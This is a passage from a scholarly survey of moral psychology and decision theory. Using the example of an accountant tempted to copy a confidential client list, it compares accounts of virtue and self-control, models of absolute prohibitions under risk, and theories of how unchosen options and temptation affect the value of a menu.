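The £600 can still be worth £600 to her even if it has no weight in her decision, since she would happily accept it for copying the office telephone list. Haug therefore distinguishes between silencing a person's motives for acting otherwise, silencing the reasons that favour acting otherwise, and silencing her judgement that acting otherwise has any value.

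McDowell sometimes went as far as the claim about value, writing in 1980 that a sacrifice which virtue requires cannot count as a genuine loss. Vigani explains that, for McDowell, a loss is something a person has reason to avoid. On this view, the virtuous accountant loses nothing by refusing the money, because she has no reason to take it.

### The cost of virtue

Many philosophers find it unbelievable that a virtuous person gives temptation no weight. In 2005, Jeffrey Seidman described a shopkeeper who can save the business that supports his family only by acting dishonestly. If losing the shop wouldn't matter to him, it is hard to understand why he has worked so hard to keep it open. Simon Blackburn had complained that nobody has the "god-like nature" of a person who isn't even tempted.

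Baxley (2007), in *The price of virtue*, argues that virtue can involve a loss and that a wise person recognises it. In one of her examples, as Haug describes it, a loyal son turns down an attractive job to look after an ailing parent. The loss to his career may pain him, and he may see it as a reason to take the job, though a weaker one than his reason to stay. Baxley still thinks that virtue differs from self-control, because someone can see what is attractive about an option without wanting to pursue it. She therefore rejects McDowell's inference that someone who weighs a reason must feel inclined to act on it.

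Haug accepts that a virtuous person can lose something by acting well, but he doubts that Baxley can admit this without also admitting that the person has a desire to act otherwise. He borrows an example from Marcia Baron, in which a man arrives at an accident where his wife is in pain but not in danger, and a stranger will die without immediate help. Virtue requires him to help the stranger first, and he may reasonably feel sad or angry about leaving his wife in pain. Haug cites decades of psychological research linking such emotions to motives for removing their causes, so the husband will very probably want to go to his wife. We would think less of him if he lacked this desire in ordinary circumstances, and he can't simply stop having it at the accident. He therefore has to overcome a desire that conflicts with what virtue requires, just as a self-controlled person does.

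If one accountant's regret about refusing the money gives her a pull of 1 toward taking it, and her self-controlled colleague feels a pull of 6, the two differ only in degree. Haug concludes that McDowell was right about what a sharp distinction requires, but that silencing is the wrong ideal for human beings. Scarre (2013), in *The continence of virtue*, accepts a difference of degree and describes virtue as self-control matured through practice and habit.

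Haug's argument works better for the husband than for the accountant. He concedes that training can remove a conflicting desire and leave the emotion in place, but thinks it absurd to demand such training for an emergency that most people never face. But an accountant handles confidential papers every working day. After twenty years she could be sorry about the practice she never started and still feel no pull towards the photocopier. Whether she feels that pull depends on her psychology, not just on whether the practice would have been worth having.

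### A narrower kind of silencing

Vigani defends silencing by limiting it to reasoning about what to do. The prospect of closing gives Seidman's shopkeeper no reason to act dishonestly, but he can still mourn the shop and be frustrated with the recession or the corrupt developer that ruined it.

Vigani explains silencing through what psychologists call construal, a person's interpretation of a situation. Suppose a man drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. A virtuous woman walking behind him sees a chance to help, so for her the bill is a reason to pick it up and return it. A vicious woman sees a chance to enrich herself, so for her it is a reason to pick it up and keep it. A self-controlled woman feels the pull of both construals, so she has to struggle before returning the money. The virtuous woman knows that other people would keep it, but her idea of how to acquire things doesn't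 include taking what belongs to others. Vigani adds that silencing may not be unique to the virtuous, since a thoroughly vicious person might see no reason to return the bill.

Haug objects that this position is inconsistent. If the shop had real value, the shopkeeper recognises some value in the dishonest option that would save it, which silencing was supposed to rule out. If its value was only apparent, he has no good reason to mourn it. The objection is fair against McDowell's claim about genuine loss, but Vigani says she does not aim to defend his use of the word "loss". She could claim only that the shop has value (a in the formula can be large) and that this value has no weight (w is 0) when he decides whether to be dishonest.

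Liberti defends a combination of this kind. Her example is Giorgio Ambrosoli, an Italian lawyer who uncovered the fraud of the banker Michele Sindona and continued his work despite explicit threats, until an assassin killed him in 1979. Liberti imagines him as a virtuous man who loved his family but had no motive to protect them by giving in to corruption. She draws on Jonathan Dancy's view that how a consideration bears on a choice depends on its context. For instance, a promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but not if someone extracted it by threats. Liberti holds that a virtuous person can regret the circumstances that made her lose something by her choice, without regretting the choice itself. An accountant might wish she had not needed the money, without wishing she had taken it.

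This answers the charge of inconsistency but not Haug's point about emotion. The shopkeeper's grief may still make him want to save the shop, even if he sees no reason to do it dishonestly.

### Desire and attention

Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, agrees that silencing happens but thinks ordinary desire can explain it, without the special kind of perception that McDowell attributes to the virtuous. A hungry person who sees ripe strawberries attends to them, thinks of buying some and gets impatient if the queue is slow. Similarly, a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg attends to him, thinks of calling an ambulance and gets impatient if her phone is slow to start. Since desire explains what the hungry person notices and feels, Sinhababu sees no need to explain the kind person differently.

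Sinhababu still has to explain why a virtuous person's desire for money doesn't make her weigh a bribe. He answers that people don't weigh things they know they won't pursue. If he has to supervise an exam on the evening of a party, he knows he is too responsible to skip the exam, so he thinks of the party wistfully, as he would if it were on another continent. Moral considerations can be silenced in the same way. Sinhababu recalls that when he ate meat, he knew about the suffering of animals but never weighed it against the taste of sausage.

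If he is right, whether the accountant weighs a temptation should depend on how strong it is. With a pull of 6 and a resistance of 10, she may know from experience that she will leave the list alone, and so never compare the two. If someone offers her £3, the pull rises to 9 and she may no longer be sure what she will do, so she would presumably start weighing. If the offer is £6, the pull rises to 12, which exceeds her resistance, and she copies the list. McDowell's virtuous accountant would not start weighing however much money she was offered.

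### Acts a person cannot bring herself to do

The accountant might also refuse by saying "I can't". In *Moral incapacity*, an essay from the 1990s, Williams (2010) discusses incapacities that express a person's character. Sometimes the act would never occur to her. Surveys can try to detect this by asking people what they considered. Not thinking of the act may be to her credit, or it may be a failing, such as feebleness.

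In Williams's more central cases, the person thinks about the act and concludes that she can't do it. Roman Altshuler explains the idea in *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, edited by Perry and Herrera (2013). An accountant with a phobia of the photocopier room would have a psychological incapacity. She might try to copy the list and fail, and she could take this into account when planning her day. With a moral incapacity, she would not try, and she would discover this about herself by deliberating. She can't drop the incapacity at will, so people who know her well can rely on it. She might still copy the list by accident if it were in a pile of other papers, because the incapacity only rules out copying it intentionally.

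One can doubt that such a person is incapable of the act. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) raises this doubt about Martin Luther's claim that he could do no other. It also discusses what happens when moral incapacities conflict, as they might for the accountant if she has promised a client a copy of the list. It answers that, other things being equal, she can neither copy the list nor break her promise, and argues that this still leaves a kind of necessity.

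In the 1980s, Harry Frankfurt used the word "unthinkable" for acts that a person cannot bring herself to will. In one example, a mother decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, then finds she can't do it. Her inability differs from a phobia because she does not want to be rid of it. McDowell's virtuous person sees no reason to do the forbidden thing, but Frankfurt's mother still thinks the reasons for giving up her child are the better ones. Similarly, an accountant might conclude that she ought to copy the list to help the police, but be unable to do it.

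### Differences in behaviour

These accounts do not all disagree about what the accountant would do.

| Account | Would a large enough payment move her? | Does she feel a pull? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control with a fixed resistance | Yes | Yes |
| McDowell | No | No |
| Vigani | No | No |
| Baxley | No, while virtue requires her to refuse | No |
| Haug | Not settled | Probably |
| Sinhababu | Yes, unless her resistance has no limit | Possibly, but she may not weigh it |
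| Williams | No, while the incapacity lasts | Possibly |
| Frankfurt | No, even if she decides to accept | Possibly |

McDowell, Vigani and Baxley disagree about what the virtuous accountant is like, particularly about whether she loses anything by refusing a bribe, but on all three accounts she refuses every one. An accountant who excludes copying the list by rule would also refuse them all. If the clients published the list, all of these accountants could act on an interest in copying it.

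Sinhababu's account does predict different behaviour if her resistance has a limit, because a large enough payment will exceed it. Frankfurt's account, unlike McDowell's, predicts that she may sincerely decide to copy the list and then not copy it. Williams's account lies between the two, since her incapacity normally shows in what she decides.

Self-control is harder to classify, because a self-controlled person may refuse any payment. Haug notes that self-controlled and temperate people may be equally reliable. If the accountant's resistance always exceeds her temptation by 4, she will refuse £600 as surely as £6, and only the effort will distinguish her from a virtuous colleague. But the need for effort can affect her behaviour. If she is so tired one evening that her resistance falls from 10 to 5, a temptation of 6 will lead her to copy the list even without payment. She might also pay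 to have the list locked away, as some economic models of temptation predict, while a colleague who feels no temptation would have no reason to.

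## The view that no gain can offset a forbidden action

Unlike the excluding accountant, the lexical accountant compares copying the client list with her other options. But she ranks copying below every option that keeps her rule, no matter how much she could gain from it.

Moral philosophers have made claims of this form about several kinds of act. As Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), Kant appeared to hold that nobody may lie, even to protect someone else from harm. The legal writer Thomas Starkie held in 1824 that nobody may deliberately convict an innocent person, even to convict any number of guilty ones. Such claims are easy to apply when the agent knows exactly what she is doing. Most objections to them concern risk, because agents often lack that knowledge, as when an accountant can't be sure what a file contains.

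### Infinite and ordered utilities

A model can represent the lexical accountant by giving copying the list a value of −∞. Adding £1 million leaves the value at −∞, so she refuses the money. But then copying the list for £1 million has the same value as copying it for nothing, and copying two lists has the same value as copying one. Someone who ranks copying below everything else could still prefer being paid for it to doing it for nothing, and copying one list to copying two.

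The alternative is to give each option two numbers, one for violations of her rule and one for money.

| Option | Violations | Pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the list and receive £5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave the list | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the list for £1 million | −1 | 1,000,000 |
| Copy the list for nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Copy two lists for £1 million | −2 | 1,000,000 |

She compares the violations first, and the pounds only if the violations are equal, so the table runs from best to worst. When she is unsure what will happen, she averages each column separately, weighting by probability. A coin toss between copying the list for nothing and leaving it therefore has the value (−0.5, 0). Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned the possibility of such utilities, and Melvin Hausner developed the theory in 1954.

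Both versions break continuity, which requires some chance of copying to make a lottery between copying and a day off exactly as good as leaving the list. For the averse accountant, that chance is one in three. If the day off stays at 5, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent (5/1,005) with copying at −1,000, and to about one in 200,000 with copying at −1 million. A larger penalty makes the chance smaller but never reduces it to zero. No such chance exists for the lexical accountant, because any chance of copying above zero makes the lottery worse than leaving the list, and a chance of zero makes it a certain day off, which is better.

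Infinite disutility breaks independence as well. Leaving the list is better than copying it, so by independence a coin toss between leaving and copying should be better than copying for certain. But if copying has infinite disutility, the coin toss and certain copying both have a value of −∞, so neither ranks higher. Ordered utilities assign (−0.5, 0) to the coin toss and (−1, 0) to certain copying, so the coin toss ranks higher, as it should. Smith explains that ordered utilities can represent an agent who meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except continuity.

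Defenders of continuity argue that people accept small chances of disaster all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory observes that many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though a car might kill them on the way.

### A one per cent chance

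Suppose the accountant wants to copy an unlabelled file for her work, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains the client list. For the averse accountant, the expected disutility of copying it is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so she copies the file if having it is worth more than 10p to her. If the disutility is infinite, the expected disutility is 0.01 × ∞ = ∞. She would then leave the file alone even if copying it would save the firm from bankruptcy, and she would do the same if the chance were one in a billion.

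Smith gives a medical example in which infinite disutility permits too much rather than too little. A patient will die without treatment, and a doctor has three medicines that would each cure the disease but might cause a fatal reaction.

| Choice | Chance of death | Infinite disutility | Ordered utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medicine | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second medicine | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
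| Third medicine | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |
| No medicine | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |

The doctor should obviously give the third medicine. But infinite disutility leaves the four choices tied, and expected utility theory permits any option that nothing else beats. It therefore forbids none of them, not even letting the patient die. Chad Lee-Stronach calls this the permissiveness problem. He defends lexical priority against it in *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) and in his thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), by switching to ordered utilities, which rank the medicines by their risks.

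Ordered utilities still rule out copying the accountant's file, even if it is worth £1 million to her, because copying it has a utility of (−0.01, 1,000,000), which ranks below (0, 0). As Barrington points out in *Deontological decision theory* (2022), an agent with ordered utilities must always take the option with the smallest risk of violating her duty. Money matters only when two acts carry the same risk, and almost any two acts differ at least slightly, so money will hardly ever affect the accountant's choice.

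### The argument from risk

In 2006 Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that absolute prohibitions cannot deal acceptably with uncertainty. In their example, a skier endangers several people's lives, perhaps unintentionally. They assumed that an absolutist would forbid killing him if he was endangering them unintentionally. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to every theory with a lexical priority. He prefers the example of criminal trials, because absolutists disagree about the skier but mostly agree that nobody may knowingly punish the innocent.

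Huemer asks how likely a violation must be before the prohibition applies. If any chance is enough, courts must never punish anyone, since guilt is never certain. Someone with an absolute duty to keep promises could hardly do anything, because any act might break a promise she has forgotten. If only certainty is enough, the prohibition almost never applies. The accountant could copy a file that was 99.9 per cent likely to be the client list if the gain was large enough.

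The remaining answer is to set a threshold of risk. Suppose the accountant may run a risk of copying a confidential list if the risk is below 5 per cent and the gain is large enough, but may never run a higher risk. Two files each have an independent 3 per cent chance of holding such a list. For a large enough gain, she may copy either file alone, but she may not copy both, because the chance that at least one holds a confidential list is 1 − 0.97² = 5.91 per cent.

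Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that an expert can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if she cuts both. The files are different, because copying one doesn't affect what is in the other.

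An absolutist could reply that the accountant must keep a running total, and may copy the second file only if she has not copied the first. Huemer answers with long series of much smaller risks. If each file carries a risk of 0.005 per cent, a thousandth of the threshold, the 1,026th file would take the total past 5 per cent, so she may not copy that file or any after it. A court system that convicted only on very strong evidence would reach its limit in the same way. If each jury had to count the risks taken by other juries, the standard of proof would rise with every conviction. If jurors counted only their own, someone who had convicted a defendant last year might need stronger evidence than the juror sitting beside her.

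Another reply is to apply the threshold to each potential victim separately, so that risks to different people don't add up. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the accountant may not copy a file that has a 10.1 per cent chance of being one client's list. But she may copy the list of one of ten clients picked at random, even though this is certain to violate someone's confidentiality, because each client faces a risk of only 10 per cent. In Huemer's version, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian, but may let a computer choose which of ten cities to destroy.

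Some absolutists forbid only intentional violations, hoping that people can be certain of their own intentions even when they are unsure of the consequences. This helps with the case of an accountant who copies a file for work and would be horrified to find the client list in it, but not with that of an accountant who copies a document to sell, knowing there is a 3 per cent chance it is confidential and not caring. The second accountant could say that she never intended to copy anything confidential. Huemer points out that a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy could offer the same excuse if he did not care whether the people he killed were civilians. An absolutist who rejects the pilot's excuse must again say how likely it has to be that the victims are innocent.

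Huemer's solution is to give up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, a chance p of a violation has weight p × W. The averse accountant already reasons this way, and her penalty could be 10 million instead of 10. She would then refuse any realistic offer, but she would still have a compensation price.

### Ignoring small risks

Lee-Stronach tries to keep lexical priority by combining ordered utilities with a rule for ignoring unlikely possibilities. The accountant drops any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely one, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compares her options as before. Suppose she sets the threshold at a twentieth of the highest probability. If a file has a 3 per cent chance of holding a confidential list, she drops that chance, because 3/97 is less than 1/20. Copying the file then doesn't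 count as a violation, and she may consider the money. She can't drop a 6 per cent chance, because 6/94 is more than 1/20.

Lee-Stronach thinks the right cut-off depends on the stakes, the quality of the agent's evidence and the time she has. Given these, it is the cut-off that would lead to the best results if she followed it as a policy. The results are themselves measured by ordered utilities, so the policy serves the consideration she ranks first.

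His own example suggests a drawback of ignoring small chances. An official ranks pedestrians' safety above passengers' satisfaction, and is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. If she raises it, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a value for safety of −1,000. If she keeps it, the chance of carelessness is 45 per cent, with a value of −2. The averages are −1 and −0.9, so ordered utilities favour keeping the limit. With a cut-off of 1 to 99, she ignores the 0.1 per cent chance and raises the limit, which is the worse option for safety on average, even though she ranks safety first.

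The rule also depends on how the agent describes the possibilities. For the two files, the accountant could list them like this:

| What the files hold | Probability |
|---|---|
| No confidential list | 94.09% |
| A list in the first file only | 2.91% |
| A list in the second file only | 2.91% |
| A list in both | 0.09% |

Each of the three possible violations is less than a twentieth as likely as no violation, so she ignores them all and copies both files. If she instead lists only "no violation" and "at least one violation", the second has a probability of 5.91 per cent, which is too high to ignore. Lee-Stronach replies that the moral theory behind the prohibition has to determine which description matters. Under a theory concerned with fairness, it might matter which client bears the risk, while under another it might matter only whether a violation occurs. This is a reasonable demand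 on a moral theory, but the accountant's rule is never to copy a confidential list, and that gives her no reason to prefer the longer description.

A fixed cut-off, which ignores any possibility below a certain probability, can exclude every possibility. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills that look the same. Ten are poisoned, and the rest would cure a friend's headache. Suppose people may ignore any risk below one in 5 million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular pill is only one in 10 million. If each pill counts as a separate possibility, all of them fall below the cut-off, including the harmless ones, and there is nothing left to calculate with. Lee-Stronach's comparison with the most likely possibility avoids this problem, but describing the possibilities in finer detail can still change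 the answer.

Barrington raises further problems that do not depend on how anyone describes the possibilities. Suppose a clinician may ignore risks below one in 500,000. One vaccine has a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient, and another, equally effective, has a one in a million chance. The clinician ignores both risks and so has no reason to prefer the safer vaccine. In another case, someone has promised not to play the trumpet while his housemate is at home, which happens on one random night a year. He ignores the one in 365 chance and plays. A rich friend then offers him a bet that wins him $1 billion if the housemate is at home and loses him one cent if not. He turns it down because he has treated the chance as zero.

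### Risk as abnormality

Smith agrees that people may ignore some risks, but he thinks low probability is the wrong test. He measures the risk of an outcome by how abnormal it would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. If someone had a fatal accident on a short drive to buy painkillers, something such as brake failure would have to explain it. Picking a poisoned pill at random from the pile would need no more explanation than picking any other pill. So, on Smith's view, a person may ignore the risk of the drive but not the risk of the pill.

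For the accountant, copying the staff holiday rota from a shared folder is like the drive, because if the client list turned out to be inside, its presence would need an explanation. Picking one of a million identical memory sticks, knowing that one holds the list, is like picking a pill. This distinction also gives Smith a reply to the argument about the $10 bill. Being hit by a car while crossing a quiet street would need an explanation, but losing a lottery for one's life would not, so a person can consistently accept the first risk and refuse the second.

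Write ab(X) for the degree of abnormality of X, with 0 for anything completely normal. Smith's rule for combining outcomes is

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y).

Explaining why "X or Y" is true requires explaining only one of them, so dividing an outcome into parts can't make every part more abnormal than the whole, though it can make every part less probable. At least one possible outcome of any act has an abnormality of 0, so the agent can never ignore every outcome. She sets aside the outcomes that are abnormal enough and uses ordinary probabilities and ordered utilities for the rest.

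The rule also removes the conflict over the two files. If a confidential list in either file would be abnormal enough to ignore, then so would a list in at least one of them. The same holds for any number of files. Suppose the accountant copies 200 files, each with a 3 per cent chance of containing a misfiled list. The chance of at least one violation is 99.8 per cent, yet she may ignore it if each misfiling would be abnormal enough. Smith acknowledges that a probable outcome can count as abnormal, and finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter cut-off when the stakes are high, and points out that his theory permits but does not require people to ignore such outcomes.

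He also has to forbid some very safe acts. If one pill in a billion is poisoned, he must forbid taking one at random for a headache, even though driving to buy painkillers may be more dangerous. Barrington's vaccines also remain a difficulty, because if both defects are abnormal enough to ignore, the clinician may use either vaccine.

### Limiting the value of gains

All the models so far give up continuity. In 2019 Lazar and Lee-Stronach proposed one that can keep it, by limiting the total value of gains instead of making violations infinitely bad. Suppose the accountant assigns a value of −2,000 to copying the confidential client list, and a value of 100m/(m + 1,000) to a gain of m pounds. Then £1,000 is worth 50 and £1 million is worth about 99.9, but no sum is worth as much as 100. She will not copy the list for any amount of money, so she has no compensation price, even though the penalty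 is finite.

She will copy a file that has a chance p of holding a confidential list when

100m/(m + 1,000) > 2,000p.

She therefore accepts a risk of up to 2.5 per cent for £1,000, and just under 5 per cent for £1 million, but never 5 per cent. If two files each carry a 3 per cent risk and are each worth £1 million, copying one has a value of 99.9 − 60 = 39.9. Copying the other as well adds only about 0.05 and subtracts another 60, so she stops at one. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, because whether she should copy the second file depends on whether she copies the first.

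The drawback is that each further gain counts for less, which is plausible for one person's money but much less so for benefits to different people. In Smith's example, the first headache has a disutility of 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on. The total never reaches 2, so no number of headaches can be as bad as a death with a disutility of 2. But the third person's headache then counts for a quarter as much as the first person's, even though it hurts just as much.

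Barrington raises a similar problem for theories with several levels of duty. These theories need to limit the value of saving lives so that a duty not to kill can come first. Suppose the president of a charity will save 5 million lives by going to work. He can take a car that removes enough carbon from the air to save one more life, but it costs him an extra dollar. If the value of the lives he saves is already close to the limit, saving one more adds almost no value, and he may do better to keep the dollar.

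In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach gives a reason to accept some limit. He argues that the value of doing good can depend on whether one does it by acting wrongly, and cites Kant's claim that happiness has value only on the condition of a good will. This could explain why £1 million counts for little when the accountant would get it by copying the list, but not why, if she shared the money among her colleagues, the last colleague's share should count for less than the first's.

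### Filtering out risky acts

Barrington's own proposal is filtered maximisation. The agent first gives every outcome a duty value, which measures how fully she keeps her duties in it. She then removes every act whose expected duty value is too low, whatever its other benefits, and chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. This method ignores no possibilities and sets no limit on the value of gains.

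Suppose each violation has a duty value of −1, and the accountant removes any act with an expected duty value below −0.05. In the second stage, a violation has a value of −10 and each pound has a value of 1.

| Act | Expected duty value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a file worth £50, with a 3% risk | −0.03 | 49.70 |
| Copy a file worth £50, with a 0.03% risk | −0.0003 | 49.997 |
| Copy a file worth £1 million, with a 6% risk | −0.06 | Removed |
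| Copy the client list for £1 million | −1 | Removed |

If she can copy only one file, she copies the safer of the two worth £50. An accountant who ignored both risks would have no reason to prefer it. With the filter, she can also accept favourable bets on what a file contains, because she never treats an unlikely possibility as impossible.

She gives up independence. She is forbidden to copy the client list for £1 million. Suppose someone offers her a binding lottery with a 1 per cent chance of copying the list for £1 million and a 99 per cent chance of leaving it for nothing. Its expected duty value is −0.01, which passes the filter, and its expected value is 0.01 × (1,000,000 − 10) = 9,999.90, so she accepts. Independence would require her to refuse, since the lottery only replaces a 1 per cent chance of leaving the list with a 1 per cent chance of something she ranks below it. If the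 draw came out as copying and she could still back out, the filter would require her to do so.

The filter does not resolve Huemer's problem of combined risks either. Copying either of the two files with a 3 per cent risk passes the filter, but copying both has an expected duty value of −0.06 and fails. She could apply the filter to the running total of everything she has done, but after copying enough very safe files, she would have to stop.

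An observer could distinguish some of these accountants by varying the risk as well as the payment. For £1 million, the averse accountant would copy a file with a 3 per cent risk, a file with a 6 per cent risk, and the client list itself. With infinite or ordered utilities alone, she would copy none of them. With the numbers given above, if she ignored small risks, limited the value of gains or used a filter, she would copy only the file with the 3 per cent risk.

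### Exclusion and risk

Filtered maximisation is a form of exclusion, because it removes the forbidden options and then chooses the best of those that remain. Any other rule of exclusion must also specify which risky acts it removes. When every option is either "copy the list" or "leave the list", the accountant can remove the first. Copying an unlabelled file with a 3 per cent chance of holding the list fits neither description. Excluding every file that might hold the list would leave her almost nothing to copy, while excluding only files that certainly hold it would let her copy nearly anything. A cut-off between the two revives the conflict over combined risks. Nozick had already discussed this difficulty for theories of rights in the book that introduced side constraints.

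In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach considers moral theories whose prohibitions depend only on the act, not on the alternatives. If such a theory gives a verdict on every act, permits some acts that might violate a constraint, and forbids some that are not certain to, it must set a limit on acceptable risk. Lee-Stronach proves that, in a world with enough risky choices, the theory can't always treat morally equivalent courses of action alike, because a series of permitted acts can add up to the same risk as a single forbidden act. Its defenders could insist that a single act and a series are never equivalent, but they would need a reason that did not already assume they are different.

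Lee-Stronach also shows that these theories can fail to prefer the less wrongful of two acts. Suppose the accountant must copy one of two files, with risks of 10 and 90 per cent. A cut-off of 5 per cent excludes both files and gives her no reason to choose the safer one. Infinite disutility left the doctor with the same difficulty in choosing among the three medicines, although it permitted all of them instead of excluding them all.

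She can avoid this by removing every option that carries more than the lowest risk on the menu. With risks of 10 and 90 per cent, she keeps the first file and removes the second. If several options are tied for the lowest risk, she keeps them all and chooses the one that pays most. But this rule gives the same choices as ordered utilities, which also compare expected violations first and use money only to break ties. So if she can leave an unlabelled file alone at no risk, she will do so even when the chance that it holds the client list is one in a billion.

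## Whether an option that is not taken still affects value

Suppose that the day before the accountant works on the client list, her manager asks whether she would like the list locked in a cupboard overnight. She isn't going to copy it either way. Whether she should care about the cupboard depends on how she values a menu of options before she chooses from it.

### A menu worth its best option

Standard theory values a menu at the value of the best option on it. If u(x) is the value of option x, the value of menu A is

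V(A) = max u(x), for x in A.

Leaving the list uncopied has a value of 0, so a menu with only that option is worth 0. Adding the option to copy gives max(0, −10) = 0 for the averse accountant and max(0, 0) = 0 for the indifferent one. Neither would pay to have the list locked away or left out.

The two accountants would disagree about losing the option to refuse. If the manager proposed a binding instruction to copy the list, the value of the averse accountant's menu would fall from 0 to −10, and she would pay up to £10 to keep that option. The indifferent accountant would pay nothing. Choices between menus can therefore distinguish aversion from indifference even under the standard rule, but only when the option removed is the one the accountant takes.

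### Keeping options open

In 1979 the economist David Kreps described people who value extra options because they are unsure what they will want. Someone booking a table for next week may prefer a restaurant that serves steak and fish to one that serves only steak, even though she will order only one dish. Kreps modeled such a person as if she expected to have one of several possible tastes and to choose the best option for whichever taste she turned out to have.

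Suppose the accountant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the police will ask her tomorrow for evidence of a fraud against the clients. Copying the list would then be worth 5 to her. Otherwise it is worth −10. With the list locked away, her menu is worth 0. With the list out, it is worth

0.1 × max(0, 5) + 0.9 × max(0, −10) = 0.5.

She would pay up to 50p to keep the cupboard open, but she would hate to commit herself to copying the list, because that has an expected value of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.5. If the police never ask, she leaves the list alone, and a witness sees the same refusal as before.

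In Kreps's model, adding an option to a menu can raise the menu's value but never lower it. The option adds nothing if the agent is certain that it will never be strictly better than everything else on the menu. The open cupboard is therefore worthless to an accountant who is sure she will always be averse to copying, or sure she will always be indifferent to it.

### Temptation

An option that is not taken can also make a menu worse. A dieter may prefer a restaurant without a dessert trolley, even if she is confident she would order fruit. Gul and Pesendorfer modelled this in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) with two periods. The agent chooses a menu in the first period and an option from it in the second, when a worse option may tempt her.

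Their model gives each option two values. The first, u, is what the option is worth to her if she has no alternative, and the second, v, is how tempting it is. (Here v no longer stands for the value of copying relative to abstaining.) The value of a menu is

V(A) = max (u + v) − max v,

where she takes each maximum over the whole menu. When she chooses from the menu, she picks the option with the highest u + v. The difference between the highest v on the menu and the v of the option she picks is the cost of her self-control.

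Suppose that for one accountant leaving the list has u = 0 and v = 0, while copying it has u = −10 and v = 6. Leaving has a total of 0 and copying a total of −4, so she leaves the list. But the most tempting option on the menu has a v of 6, so the menu is worth

max(0, −4) − max(0, 6) = 0 − 6 = −6.

If the manager locks the list away, her only option is to leave, and the menu is worth 0. She would therefore pay up to £6 to have the list locked away, even though she wouldn't copy it if it were out. An accountant with the same aversion but no temptation has v = 0 for both options, so her menu is worth max(0, −10) − 0 = 0, and she would pay nothing.

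If copying had a temptation of 12, its total would be 2. The accountant would copy the list, and the menu would be worth 2 − 12 = −10, the same as if copying were her only option.

| Accountant | List locked away | List left out | Must copy | What she does if the list is out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Averse, no temptation | 0 | 0 | −10 | Leaves it |
| Unsure what she will want | 0 | 0.5 | −8.5 | Leaves it, unless the police ask |
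| Tempted by 6 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Leaves it |
| Tempted by 12 | 0 | −10 | −10 | Copies it |

The second and fourth accountants both leave the list alone every time, so only their choices about the cupboard distinguish them. Those choices give an economist some way to study the contrast between virtue and self-control.

Temptation also makes the compensation price depend on when the offer is made. The day before, the accountant whose temptation is 6 would want £10 to commit herself to copying the list. Alone with the list the next day, she would copy it for anything above £4, because her temptation offsets the other £6. This assumes that the payment adds to u and is not itself tempting. An experimenter who made offers only when she was alone with the list would underestimate her aversion by £6.

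The main new condition behind the formula is set betweenness: if an agent likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the menu that combines them ranks between the two, possibly level with either. The tempted accountants satisfy it, since −6 and −10 both lie within the range from −10 to 0. The accountant who is unsure what she will want violates it, because her combined menu is better than either of its parts. Someone who would rather be forced to copy than feel guilty for copying when she could have refused also violates it, because her combined menu is worse than either part.

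A value of −6 does not prove that the accountant expects to resist. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she will give in and copy the list, and a 40 per cent chance that she will feel no temptation. Her menu is also worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0 = −6, so she too would pay up to £6 for the cupboard. To tell the two apart, an observer has to know what each expects to do, or see what each does when the list is left within reach.

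### Paying to lose an option

Outside a laboratory, it is difficult to observe what people would have done with an option they wanted removed, because they usually get it removed. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, got around this problem by giving many people the menu they had tried to avoid.

Her 120 subjects in New York each wrote down a strange event from their life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope containing it in front of everyone and looked surprised. The subjects then learned that they would spend up to an hour watching a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, at random moments, they would have to give the last number they had seen, and they would earn $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of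 the five answers.

Subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and the freedom to decide during the task. Half the time they got the freedom to decide, regardless of their ranking. Otherwise a lottery assigned the menu, with better odds for the menus they had ranked higher. Toussaert also asked some subjects how much they would pay, from 1 to 50 cents, to swap a lower-ranked menu for a higher one, and asked others how many extra minutes of the task they would do for the same swap, from 1 to 10.

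The most common ranking, given by 43 people (36 per cent), was that of the tempted accountant who resists, with no access first, the freedom to decide second and guaranteed access last. Of these, 25 would pay to have the story removed. When Toussaert reclassified everyone by what they would pay, the group shrank to 28 people, or 23 per cent. Only 2.5 per cent had the ranking of someone who is sure of giving in, for whom the freedom to decide is no better than guaranteed access.

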